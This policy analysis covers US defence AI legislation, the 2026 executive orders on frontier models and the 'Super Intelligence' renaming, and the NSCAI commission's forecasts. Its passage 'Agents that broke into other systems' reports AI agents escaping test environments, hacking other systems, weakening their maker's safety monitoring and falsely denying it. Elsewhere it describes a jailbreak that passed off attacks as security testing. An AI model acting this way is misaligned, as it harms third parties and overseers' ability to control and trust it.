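Even an active committee might meet only three or four times before the report is due, according to Basumallik and colleagues, and Congress gave it no staff or money of its own. They fear that its busy members will pass the work to subordinates, who could satisfy Congress with a report and leave the harder disagreements for later. The Pentagon is short of such subordinates. Its office for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, Oliverio reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

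Basumallik and colleagues put more hope in the eleven months between the report and the committee's expiry, when members could turn their findings into policy. The act sets no tasks for that period, so whether they do so will probably depend on senators such as Banks continuing to ask.

### Testing models and protecting them from theft

In three other sections of the fiscal 2026 act, Congress dealt with models that exist now.

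Section 1533 of the FY2026 NDAA requires a team under the Pentagon's AI chief to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. The Pentagon had until 1 June 2026 to create the team, which has until 1 June 2027 to finish the framework. The Pentagon must then assess all its major AI systems by January 2028 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, 2025). The framework must cover performance, testing, security and ethical principles, and the team may set stricter tests for riskier uses. Officials can rely on assessments by other agencies, so they would not need to repeat NIST's work.

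These deadlines are long given how fast the technology changes. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release, but the framework that would give the Pentagon a standard test is not due until about 530 days after the act was signed. Congress may have been realistic, since agencies often miss shorter deadlines, but the first assessments will mostly cover models that the Pentagon chose without the framework.

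A bigger problem is that the definition of a "major" system covers only those with at least 500 users a year and excludes those still in research and testing. Under this definition, the Pentagon must assess a popular tool for drafting memos if a breach would do serious harm, but it need not assess a model that 40 specialists use to plan cyberattacks. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the most powerful systems may well have few users.

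Section 1513 covers the security of AI that the Pentagon buys. The department must write standards against insider threats, tampering and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. It must then include the standards in contracts with companies that develop, store or host AI for it. Congress told officials to weigh the risks against the drawbacks of slowing development. Toh, in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (2025), objected that the section ignores a privacy risk, since someone with access to a model can sometimes reconstruct personal data from its training.

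Section 6601 requires the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. It is the section most clearly about frontier models, because those are the ones a government is most likely to try to steal. Companies can ignore this guidance, so section 1513 has more force because it applies through contracts, which contractors can lose if they do not comply. However, section 1513 does not cover developers that sell nothing to the Pentagon, however powerful their models are.

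How cautious these measures turn out to be depends on the people carrying them out. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy created a "Barrier Removal Board" to deal with whatever slows AI down, and Kraus thinks the assessment framework may end up less concerned with safety than its text suggests. Kraus sees more agreement between Congress and the Pentagon on cybersecurity, which both want and which doesn't require doubting the model itself.

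### How much of each act concerns frontier AI

The AI sections of the fiscal 2019 and 2021 acts contain nothing specifically about frontier or general AI. The fiscal 2024 act has the bug bounty and the watermarking prize. For the next two acts a rough count is possible, putting each provision in one category according to its main purpose:

| Main purpose | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
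| Adoption, staff and infrastructure | 16 | 6 |
| Oversight, security and limits on use | 4 | 6 |
| Foreign products and investment | 1 | 3 |
| Frontier or general AI | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 23 | 17 |

The fiscal 2025 column categorises the entries in ETO's list, which covers the whole act and treats one subtitle as a single entry. The two frontier provisions are the NSA's centre and section 225. The fiscal 2026 column uses the AI provisions that Kraus describes, except those on general procurement reform, batteries and police powers over drones. It counts sections 1535 and 6601 as frontier provisions.

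Kraus covered the most significant provisions, so the second column probably omits some minor ones on adoption and overstates the fall from 16 to 6. If the fiscal 2026 act has nearly two dozen AI provisions, as Basumallik and colleagues found, the two frontier provisions make up about 9 percent of them, the same share as the year before. Adding sections 1533 and 1513, which will apply to frontier models as well as simpler software, brings the share to between a sixth and a quarter.

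Counting every provision equally overstates the importance of those on AGI. Section 1535 provides no funding, whereas Congress authorised $150 million a year for two years to restrict American investment in Chinese technology, including AI. The frontier provisions of 2026 are new mainly in their subject and the rank of the officials involved. By volume and funding, Congress's AI legislation was still mostly about adoption and China, as the Commission had advised.

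Congress took some steps on oversight. It banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems and required the Pentagon to tell lawmakers about every waiver of its rules on autonomous weapons. It also required intelligence agencies to track how well their AI systems work and whether those systems are safe and lawful. Toh called the rules for intelligence agencies "threadbare" compared with Biden's 2024 guidance, but welcomed them as a sign that Congress, and not only the president, has a say in how national security agencies govern AI.

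### The bills for fiscal 2027

The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill for fiscal 2027 by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June 2026, and the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own by 18 to 9 on 12 June, MeriTalk reported. The full House had passed its version by 22 July, the last date listed for the U.S. Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to open debate, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft.

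The Anthropic dispute had made autonomous weapons a prominent issue, and both chambers responded. The House bill would give the Pentagon a year to update its policies, including Directive 3000.09, its main rule on autonomous weapons. According to JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the provision also covers AI that only recommends or influences decisions about the use of force. The Pentagon would need procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and stops an attack.

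In his June memorandum, Trump had already given the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive. The House was slower but more specific. The Senate committee went further and wrote detailed rules into the bill itself. It kept the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" but did not say whether the Pentagon could still waive the rules in an emergency. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that such detailed rules should expire after a year or two so that Congress has to revisit them.

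**Procurement.** The House bill has a framework for getting new AI models onto Pentagon platforms quickly, including security approval and governance. Provisions in the two drafts would also promote competition among AI suppliers, encourage large-scale use of AI agents and have the Pentagon report AI incidents and vulnerabilities internally. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) found the House friendlier to industry on innovation policy and the Senate sometimes more rigid. Both chambers were concerned that the Pentagon had not used the flexible powers Congress had already given it, a complaint the commissioners had made about hiring.

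The most ambitious ideas on adversary AI and AGI came from outside the committees' drafts. With Honor, a group that supports veterans in Congress, proposed in its *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) that the Pentagon's annual report on China assess the country's progress toward AGI. It also proposed making threats from AGI part of the AI chief's job.

Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" in an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. Congress, 2026). The amendment would rewrite section 238 of the fiscal 2019 act, in which Congress first organised the Pentagon's AI work, and add "artificial general intelligence" to the section's title. Harrigan defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts in a wide variety of fields, including cyberattacks, persuasion and self-improvement.

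Harrigan's proposal would have the Pentagon run war games about AGI, prepare plans for a crisis and study how to keep dangerous systems from spreading, possibly borrowing from the secrecy rules for nuclear weapons design. The Pentagon would also assess the value of a secure, centralised project to build AGI under its own leadership. Unlike section 1535, the proposal sets requirements for expert staff, including knowledge of alignment research, and would have every general and admiral learn how difficult AI is to control. As an amendment it had no legal force, but it shows how much further some members wanted to go six months after Congress had ordered a committee.

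**Chip controls.** Chips have had the most political attention. Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) that by July lawmakers were trying to add three export-control bills to the defence act. Faisal describes them in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026):

- The *AI Overwatch Act* would stop Nvidia and others from selling chips of the Blackwell class, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
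- The *Chip Security Act* would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The *MATCH Act* would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, with 150 days for allies to align their own controls. Negotiators softened the part on servicing from a ban to a requirement for American permission.

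In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI asked for joint controls on chipmaking machines but warned against broad controls on chips. Congress would now write into law a policy that presidents have so far set by regulation. While the law was in force, a future administration could not relax the policy without new legislation.

A year earlier, negotiators had left a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of the fiscal 2026 act after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. This time Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle among the committee leaders. On 3 December he publicly supported the three bills for the first time, according to Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Negotiators had not released the final text of the defence act by 4 December, and both chambers still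 had to pass it.

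## The "super intelligence" order and frontier-model policy in 2026

While Congress was drafting its defence bills, executive branch officials faced the more immediate problem of models that could break into computers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. The company gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could secure their own software.

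If a model finds a flaw in a bank's login page, the discovery can help the bank write a patch or help a thief write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw. Giving defenders the model first lets them patch flaws before thieves have a comparable one. The head start lasts only until another developer catches up, and organisations outside the programme benefit less.

Outside evidence supports part of Anthropic's claim. Epoch AI found in June that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. In July Anthropic reported that the model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. Experts had been examining HAWK for two years, while the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers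 withdrew it the next day.

### The June order on frontier models

Trump's 2 June order set up a government version of the same head start. Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* called the order a fundamental shift from the administration's hands-off approach.

The order published in the Federal Register has the National Security Agency test models' cyber abilities in a classified process. The agency's director then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", and officials can help choose those partners. The partners would presumably resemble the organisations in Project Glasswing.

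Unlike Biden's 2023 threshold, which was based on the number of operations used in training, Trump's depends only on how capable a model is at hacking. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

An earlier, stricter draft asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), but officials dropped it two weeks before the signing after companies complained of overregulation. In Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), an unnamed source credited David Sacks, who advises Trump from outside the White House, with securing the 30-day window and keeping the framework voluntary. Another official pushed for a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing. The clause limits how agencies can interpret the order,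 but Congress could still create a licensing system.

The Congressional Research Service warned that the framework would have gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the definition was too narrow, or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. It also said that a government collection of sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

The administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the same analysis, dated 9 July, which does not name the model or the legal authority. A company that expects officials to intervene anyway has a strong reason to cooperate, so the word "voluntary" is harder to take at face value. Case-by-case intervention is also less predictable than a licensing system with published criteria, which the companies had resisted.

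### Agents that broke into other systems

The June order mainly addressed people who attack computers with AI. Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting them, including those who use AI agents to access data illegally.

Over the following months, companies also disclosed misbehavior by their own AI agents. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". According to Reuters, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

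On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News reported that OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

American criminal law fits these cases badly. The main federal anti-hacking statute, 18 U.S.C. 1030, largely covers people who knowingly or intentionally enter a computer without permission. It clearly applies to a thief who orders an agent to steal medical records, but it is much harder to apply to a company whose agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter. The European Commission has taken a regulatory route instead and was planning formal investigations of both companies in December, according to Bloomberg.

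Most of the incidents became public too late to have influenced the June order. On 29 September, Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch at the White House to discuss AI risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026). Hours later, he signed an order on what to call the technology. The incidents are more likely to have influenced the lunch discussion than the June order.

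### What the September order changed

Trump had proposed the new name a week earlier at the United Nations, where he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes, and Stanciuc notes that the order cites no other consultation.

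The White House also made a more serious argument, that "artificial intelligence", a phrase the computer scientist John McCarthy used in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop, implies tools that merely copy human thinking. The order's text, which Giella quotes, describes today's frontier systems as doing "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". That is a fair point about the leading models. If Trump had given the new name only to them, it would have indicated something about a system's abilities.

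He gave it instead to every system that meets the definition of AI in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), including an ordinary spam filter. Suppose the word "refund" appears in 20 percent of junk messages and 1 percent of genuine ones, and that half of all mail is junk. The chance that a message containing "refund" is junk is

0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.01) ≈ 0.95,

so the filter moves it to the junk folder. People set the objective, which is to keep junk out of the inbox. The filter makes a prediction (95 percent) and a decision (move the message), and the decision changes a virtual environment, the user's mailbox. The filter therefore meets every part of the definition, and in federal usage it is Super Intelligence, as is Claude Mythos.

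The federal definition could cause trouble in legislation. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called on Congress to ban superintelligence. A bill that used the federal definition would ban more than he intended, including spam filters.

The order, number 14434, applies to official letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents "to the maximum extent permitted by law". Statutes keep the old term, and agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, says the practical difficulty for companies is managing two vocabularies that refer to the same systems in some settings but perhaps not in all. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, adds that the terms in federal documents could diverge from those in international standards and state laws. The day after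 the federal order, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", which ensured that federal and California usage would differ.

One part of the order could still change policy. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to submit draft legislation with a federal definition of Super Intelligence and any changes to the existing definition of AI. No draft appears to have become public by early December, so it is unclear whether Kratsios met the 28 November deadline. A definition based on ability could give Congress a legal category for the most powerful models, while one that copied the present wording would only change the name.

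Trump has called people who use the old term "the enemy". Agencies have mostly complied with the order, according to Giella, but not consistently. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, its programme for securing AI supply chains, describes it as a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence in science, but half of the 12 Office of Science projects it listed had "AI" in their names or descriptions. The White House website still had a link to "AI.Gov" in the menu above its fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

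### The accord and the two task forces

The companies also signed an accord on 29 September. It was separate from the order (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), and *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong 2026) describes it as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. Vice President JD Vance presented it as an example of working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

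Trump posted two pages with his signature and those of six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Stanciuc describes the pages as part of the order, so they may not show who signed the accord.

The accord calls on companies to maintain rigorous internal controls so that their technology works as planned, and to find and fix problems quickly. It resembles in form the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained from seven companies in July 2023. Neither made companies liable for breaking their promises.

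The Justice Department has since given the accord a little more weight. On 3 December it issued a nine-page memorandum on how prosecutors will judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use Super Intelligence. The memorandum cites the accord on internal controls, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). The department insisted that it would not become a "general regulator" of AI. But prosecutors often consider a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to charge it, so ignoring the accord could count against a company.

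According to the Department of Justice (2026), Stephen Weiss, a senior official who helped prepare the guidance, wanted companies to "scope agent authority, monitor impact in real time, and welcome independent testing". If a company told an agent to look for weaknesses in its own network and the agent broke into a supplier's, prosecutors could ask whether the company had limited the agent's access, whether anyone was watching, and whether outsiders had tested the agent. These are sensible questions about the kind of incident OpenAI disclosed, but prosecutors would ask them only after they had begun to investigate a possible crime.

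Weiss co-chairs the department's Super Intelligence Task Force, which is easy to confuse with the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Newsweek treated them as one body. They have different leaders and duties:

- *The White House force.* Trump announced it on 4 October. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Trump said that it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, the Associated Press reported. It had adopted a charter by mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.
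- *The Justice Department task force.* It coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI and is its main link to the White House force, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

The unusual pairing of an intelligence chief with a consumer-protection regulator suggests that Trump wanted the force to deal with public complaints about AI as well as foreign threats. Neither body gains new legal powers over developers from its name.

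### The new term at the Pentagon

Pentagon staff now have to use "Super Intelligence" (SI) in new strategies, letters and web pages, but the order does not change their legal duties. The committee that Congress ordered in the fiscal 2026 defence act is still called the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, and the act's deadlines for assessing AI models still apply. An officer who manages a contract for "AI-enabled" maintenance software does not have to amend it, but should call the software SI in the next policy memo about it. Trump similarly made "Department of War" the department's secondary name by executive order in 2025, while its name in statute remained the Department of Defense.

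Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. The objection matters especially in a military organisation, because the name could undermine the "justified confidence" that the Commission wanted staff to have in AI. A new user might reasonably expect more complete email summaries from a tool officially called Super Intelligence, although the name does not improve them. There is no evidence yet that the name has changed how much anyone trusts the tools. Training and test results probably matter more, but the Pentagon could avoid the risk by telling users what each system can and cannot do.

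### Did policy change with the vocabulary?

Trump made the main change in policy nearly four months before the vocabulary changed, using the old terms "AI" and "frontier model".

| Date in 2026 | Act | What it covers | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | Models above a classified threshold for cyber ability | Nothing, but they may offer access for up to 30 days |
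| 29 September | Executive Order 14434 | Everything US law defines as AI | Nothing |
| 29 September | Industry accord | The companies that signed it | Keep voluntary promises about internal controls |
| 3 December | Justice Department guidance | Companies that develop, deploy or use AI | Follow existing law, with the quality of their controls counting in criminal cases |

The June order distinguishes the most capable models from the rest, while the September order uses one name for all of them. An official who wants to discuss only the dangerous models still needs the June order's terms. This is good evidence that Trump did not adopt the new term to carry out a new policy.

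The two were somewhat related, since the accord, the lunch about risks and the renaming all happened on the same day. Trump has occasionally used the name to talk about danger. "Sometimes it might be too super", he said on 4 December, adding that the country had to be a little careful. But he was defending the name at the time and did not propose a rule.

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, objects mainly to the breadth of the term. On 1 December he guaranteed that from next year Congress would use "SI" only for frontier language models that were close to or had reached the "high bar of super intelligence". That usage would be closer to the term's research meaning and is more informative than Trump's, but lawmakers would have to say who decides that a model is close to the bar, and how. Government Executive expects Democrats to control Congress from January, so Lieu's prediction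 is fairly likely to hold.

### The November proposals for mandatory testing

By autumn some of the companies were asking for more regulation than the White House wanted. In September Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In November Amodei set out the legislation he wanted in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, let outsiders test them and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block training runs it considered too risky. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

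Amodei's waiting period addresses a risk that the June order leaves out. A model that speeds up AI research can affect the world before anyone outside the company uses it, so a test shortly before release may come too late. The waiting period would begin while the model was still inside the laboratory. It would require the government to know what companies were doing there, which is why he wanted evaluators on the premises.

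Other companies made a weaker promise that month. On 9 November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and seven others joined six countries in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and set no deadlines. The United States did not sign. Kratsios had told the UN Security Council in September that governments should avoid new international structures that might constrain innovation.

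Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets control of the rules meant for it and uses them to keep competitors out. The worry is reasonable, because a company worth more than a trillion dollars can afford assessors and lawyers that a start-up can't. Anthropic had also just sold shares to the public, and its investors would gain if rules held back its rivals.

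The charge of capture fits some parts of the plan better than others. Mandatory assessments could burden a small developer, depending on where Congress set the threshold. The waiting period would mostly burden the leaders, because only they have models strong enough to trigger it. A competitor a few months behind could use the time to catch up, and if that competitor were Chinese, an American law would not make it wait. The risk of losing ground to China is a more serious objection to the plan than capture, and the same fear of falling behind led the Commission to set its 2025 deadline.

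## The Commission's forecasts compared with what happened

The 2025 deadline has passed, and there is now enough evidence to test much of what the commissioners wrote. However, their forecasts about China and AI research covered a decade that does not end until 2031. They also wrote warnings, and a warning may fail to come true because people acted on it. If chip controls have slowed Chinese laboratories, for instance, China's failure to overtake the United States does not show that the commissioners were wrong to worry.

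It is fair to blame the commissioners for leaving out a subject only if someone had already raised it. By March 2021, OpenAI had published its papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, and the commissioners cited the GPT-3 paper. Nobody could have known then that ChatGPT would reach 100 million weekly users within a year of its release, or that Chinese companies would give away some of the world's best models.

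### China's progress

The Commission's best-known forecast was that China "could surpass the United States as the world's AI superpower" within a decade. Its January 2021 draft cited only one source for this, a ranking of countries by the news organisation Tortoise Media. The word "could" makes the forecast almost impossible to disprove. Schmidt made a bolder prediction in a CBS News interview about the report, saying that China would catch up in "a few years, not five years".

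More than five years later, he has been only slightly wrong about the best models. The Atlantic Council's *Artificial Intelligence Technology & Innovation* finds that American laboratories still release the most capable models, but that their lead is narrowing. Chinese companies have done better with models that anyone can download. Their share of use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, rose from 1.2 percent at the end of 2024 to 30 percent during 2025. The Atlantic Council treats this as a share of global AI use, which probably overstates the Chinese share, because most people who use ChatGPT or Gemini never use OpenRouter.

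### Cyberattacks and disinformation

The forecast about cyberattacks has held up best. NSCAI expected machine learning to help in every phase of an attack and to make attacks faster, stealthier and easier to scale. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. The attackers presented the work to Claude as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, from looking for flaws to sorting stolen data. The group got into only a few of its targets, and some of the passwords in Claude's results did not work.

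The commissioners' evidence was weaker than their conclusion. They pointed out that malware that rewrites itself already made up more than 90 percent of malicious program files, but programmers had been writing such malware since about 1990, mostly without AI. They also expected attackers to rely on cheap, widely available tools, but this group used a leading American company's product. Their opening chapter presented all five threats as things that adversaries would do to the United States, which left out AI agents that break into systems without orders, as some did in 2026.

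The Commission predicted that propagandists would send "a million individualized messages", each based on a profile of the recipient, instead of one message to a million people. GoLaxy, a Chinese company, seems to have tried to build a tool for this. In 2025 Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described leaked documents from the company, which had collected profiles of at least 117 members of Congress. GoLaxy denied building such a tool, and the documents did not show that it had run a campaign in the United States.

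There is less evidence that tailoring a message makes it much more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade, or telling it to use a lot of facts and evidence, made far more difference than giving it personal information about the listener. The most persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. The commissioners were therefore right to worry about AI propaganda, but they may have put too much weight on personal data.

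### The verdict on "AI-ready by 2025"

NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* describes an AI-ready Pentagon as one whose service members have basic digital skills and the infrastructure and software to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. The commissioners wanted the Pentagon to set performance goals for readiness by the end of 2021.

By that description, the Pentagon missed the 2025 deadline, although no auditor appears to have measured it against the Commission's target. The clearest evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts required AI skills. It therefore could not say how many more specialists it needed. All three of GAO's recommendations were still open in September 2025, and the Pentagon did not expect to finish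 acting on one of them until March 2027, six years after the Commission's final report.

The Pentagon was also slow to decide who was in charge. In February 2022 the deputy secretary called for a charter for CDAO, the department's new AI office, by 1 June. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) found that the charter was still a draft two years later, and officials said the lack of a policy had caused confusion about the office's responsibilities. The office's plan for carrying out the department's 2023 AI strategy was late too, but it had been approved by the time the report came out. In June 2026 the DoW Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) announced a review of recommendations still open from this and other evaluations.

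The commissioners wanted shared data platforms, and the Pentagon launched one, Advana, in 2021. It collects data from 437 systems, but auditors found that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had not put in place several required controls on the connections between them, MeriTalk reported. The Pentagon also published a better strategy in 2023, after which the Government Accountability Office closed an earlier recommendation on that subject.

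The Commission had wanted the head of the Pentagon's AI office to report directly to the secretary of defense. In 2025 the department instead moved the office, known as CDAO, from under the deputy secretary to under the head of research and engineering. Some analysts feared that this would sideline it. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, argues in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the office now moves faster. He would be unlikely to say otherwise in public, but staff got access to GenAI.mil quickly, which gives his claim some support.

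The Pentagon's AI funding also seems to have fallen well short of what the Commission wanted. Marine Corps Times (2021) put the Pentagon's AI research budget at about $1.5 billion when the Commission asked for $8 billion a year by 2025. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2025 included about $1.8 billion for AI, though such totals depend on whether officials count the AI inside larger weapons programmes.

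The Pentagon came closest to meeting the deadline on access to software, opening GenAI.mil in December 2025. Because the deadline was a goal rather than a forecast, missing it reflects worse on the Pentagon than on the commissioners. Still, the commissioners gave the department less than five years to change how it hired, purchased and fought, even though they had written that it could take more than a year to approve one software application.

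### The direction of AI research

The Commission predicted in its final report that the next decade of research would "likely be defined by" efforts to build existing knowledge into AI, find new ways for it to learn and make it more robust. It expected *hybrid AI*, which combines different techniques, to be one of the areas at the forefront. The best-known kind is *neuro-symbolic* AI, which joins a neural network to a program that follows explicit rules. In a medical system, for example, the network might recognise a tumour on a scan, and the rules might then exclude any drug the patient is allergic to.

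Companies made most of their progress by a different route, at least in the first half of the decade, training very large neural networks on more data with more computing power. The Computing Community Consortium's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) describes the present period as powered by deep networks, language models and other foundation models. This approach was partly foreseeable in 2021, because the scaling laws had already given companies a reason to build larger models. But many researchers doubted that scale would be enough, and the commissioners cited a public debate between experts on the question.

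Government funding for the hybrid approach remained small. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) reports that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, budgeted about $47 million over four years for its main neuro-symbolic programme. In March 2026 the New Lines Institute (2026) was still asking for $1.5 billion over five years for such research, arguing that machine learning alone may never be reliable enough for safety-critical uses.

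The forecast was partly right. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems by using a language model to suggest new lines and points and a rule-based program to work out what followed. Proof-checking software has since played a similar part in much larger mathematical results. But even in these systems, the neural network usually generates the ideas. The commissioners were also right that models would need fewer human labels. They expected this to reduce the demand for very large data sets, but language models learned without labels and used more data than ever.

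### Public and private spending

The commissioners misjudged who would pay for AI. In the January draft, NSCAI argued that "even large tech firms" could not make the big investments America would need to stay ahead. It therefore looked to Congress for the money, and *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021) set a target of $32 billion a year for non-defence research.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That is about ten times the $40 billion a year that the Commission wanted the government to spend on all AI research. Federal spending stayed far below the Commission's targets.

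Companies were mostly buying buildings, chips and power equipment, while the Commission wanted to fund research that might not attract private money, such as better ways to test AI and protect personal data. Private investment on this scale therefore does not make the federal money unnecessary, though it does undermine the argument that companies could not afford to keep America ahead. Senators were slow to adjust. *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, their AI Working Group's 2024 roadmap, still used the Commission's target.

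### Subjects the report left out or barely touched

The commissioners saw that AI was becoming concentrated in a few companies. They cited an October 2020 paper by Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed, who had found that the cost of computing was pushing less wealthy universities out of leading research. VentureBeat noted that the Commission treated this concentration as a threat to competition and a cause of brain drain.

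The commissioners largely missed the effect on the government itself. They did not plan for a product whose most important abilities only its maker could measure before release. Buchanan and Collins's *The AI Grand Bargain* names only four companies, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, as leaders on almost all measures of general ability. CNAS (2025) describes the government as "playing catch-up" with the expertise inside such companies and doubts that voluntary information sharing will be enough.

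**Theft of model weights.** The commissioners understood that a stolen model was close to a finished product, but they treated its theft as an ordinary cybersecurity problem. Florian Tramèr and colleagues had already shown in 2016 that a thief might not need to break in. They reconstructed simple models on commercial services, including Amazon's, by sending them questions and studying the answers. Chinese companies' alleged distillation of American models in 2026 works on a similar principle. No foreign government is publicly known to have stolen a leading laboratory's weights, which would be the most serious form of this risk. But someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023, about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers.

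**Freely downloadable models.** The danger of releasing a strong language model was a public controversy two years before the Commission's report. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the model to produce spam and propaganda. It released the full version that November after seeing little evidence of misuse. Schmidt and Work did recognize that AI was spreading, and wrote that it was "often open-source, and diffusing rapidly".

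The commissioners feared that Chinese platforms would win foreign users and collect their data. As Brookings explains, many Chinese companies instead release models that developers can adapt and run on their own computers, while most of the top American models are available only through paid services. A downloaded model need not send any data to China, but it can still contain Chinese censorship or security flaws, and developers who build products around it may come to depend on Chinese companies for new versions.

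**Electricity.** The commissioners put energy technology last on a list of eight priorities for their proposed National Technology Foundation, separately from AI. In the draft's introduction to AI, they discussed its energy use in terms of efficient chips for phones and other small devices. In 2019 Emma Strubell and colleagues had warned about the energy used to train language models, but mainly because of its cost and carbon emissions.

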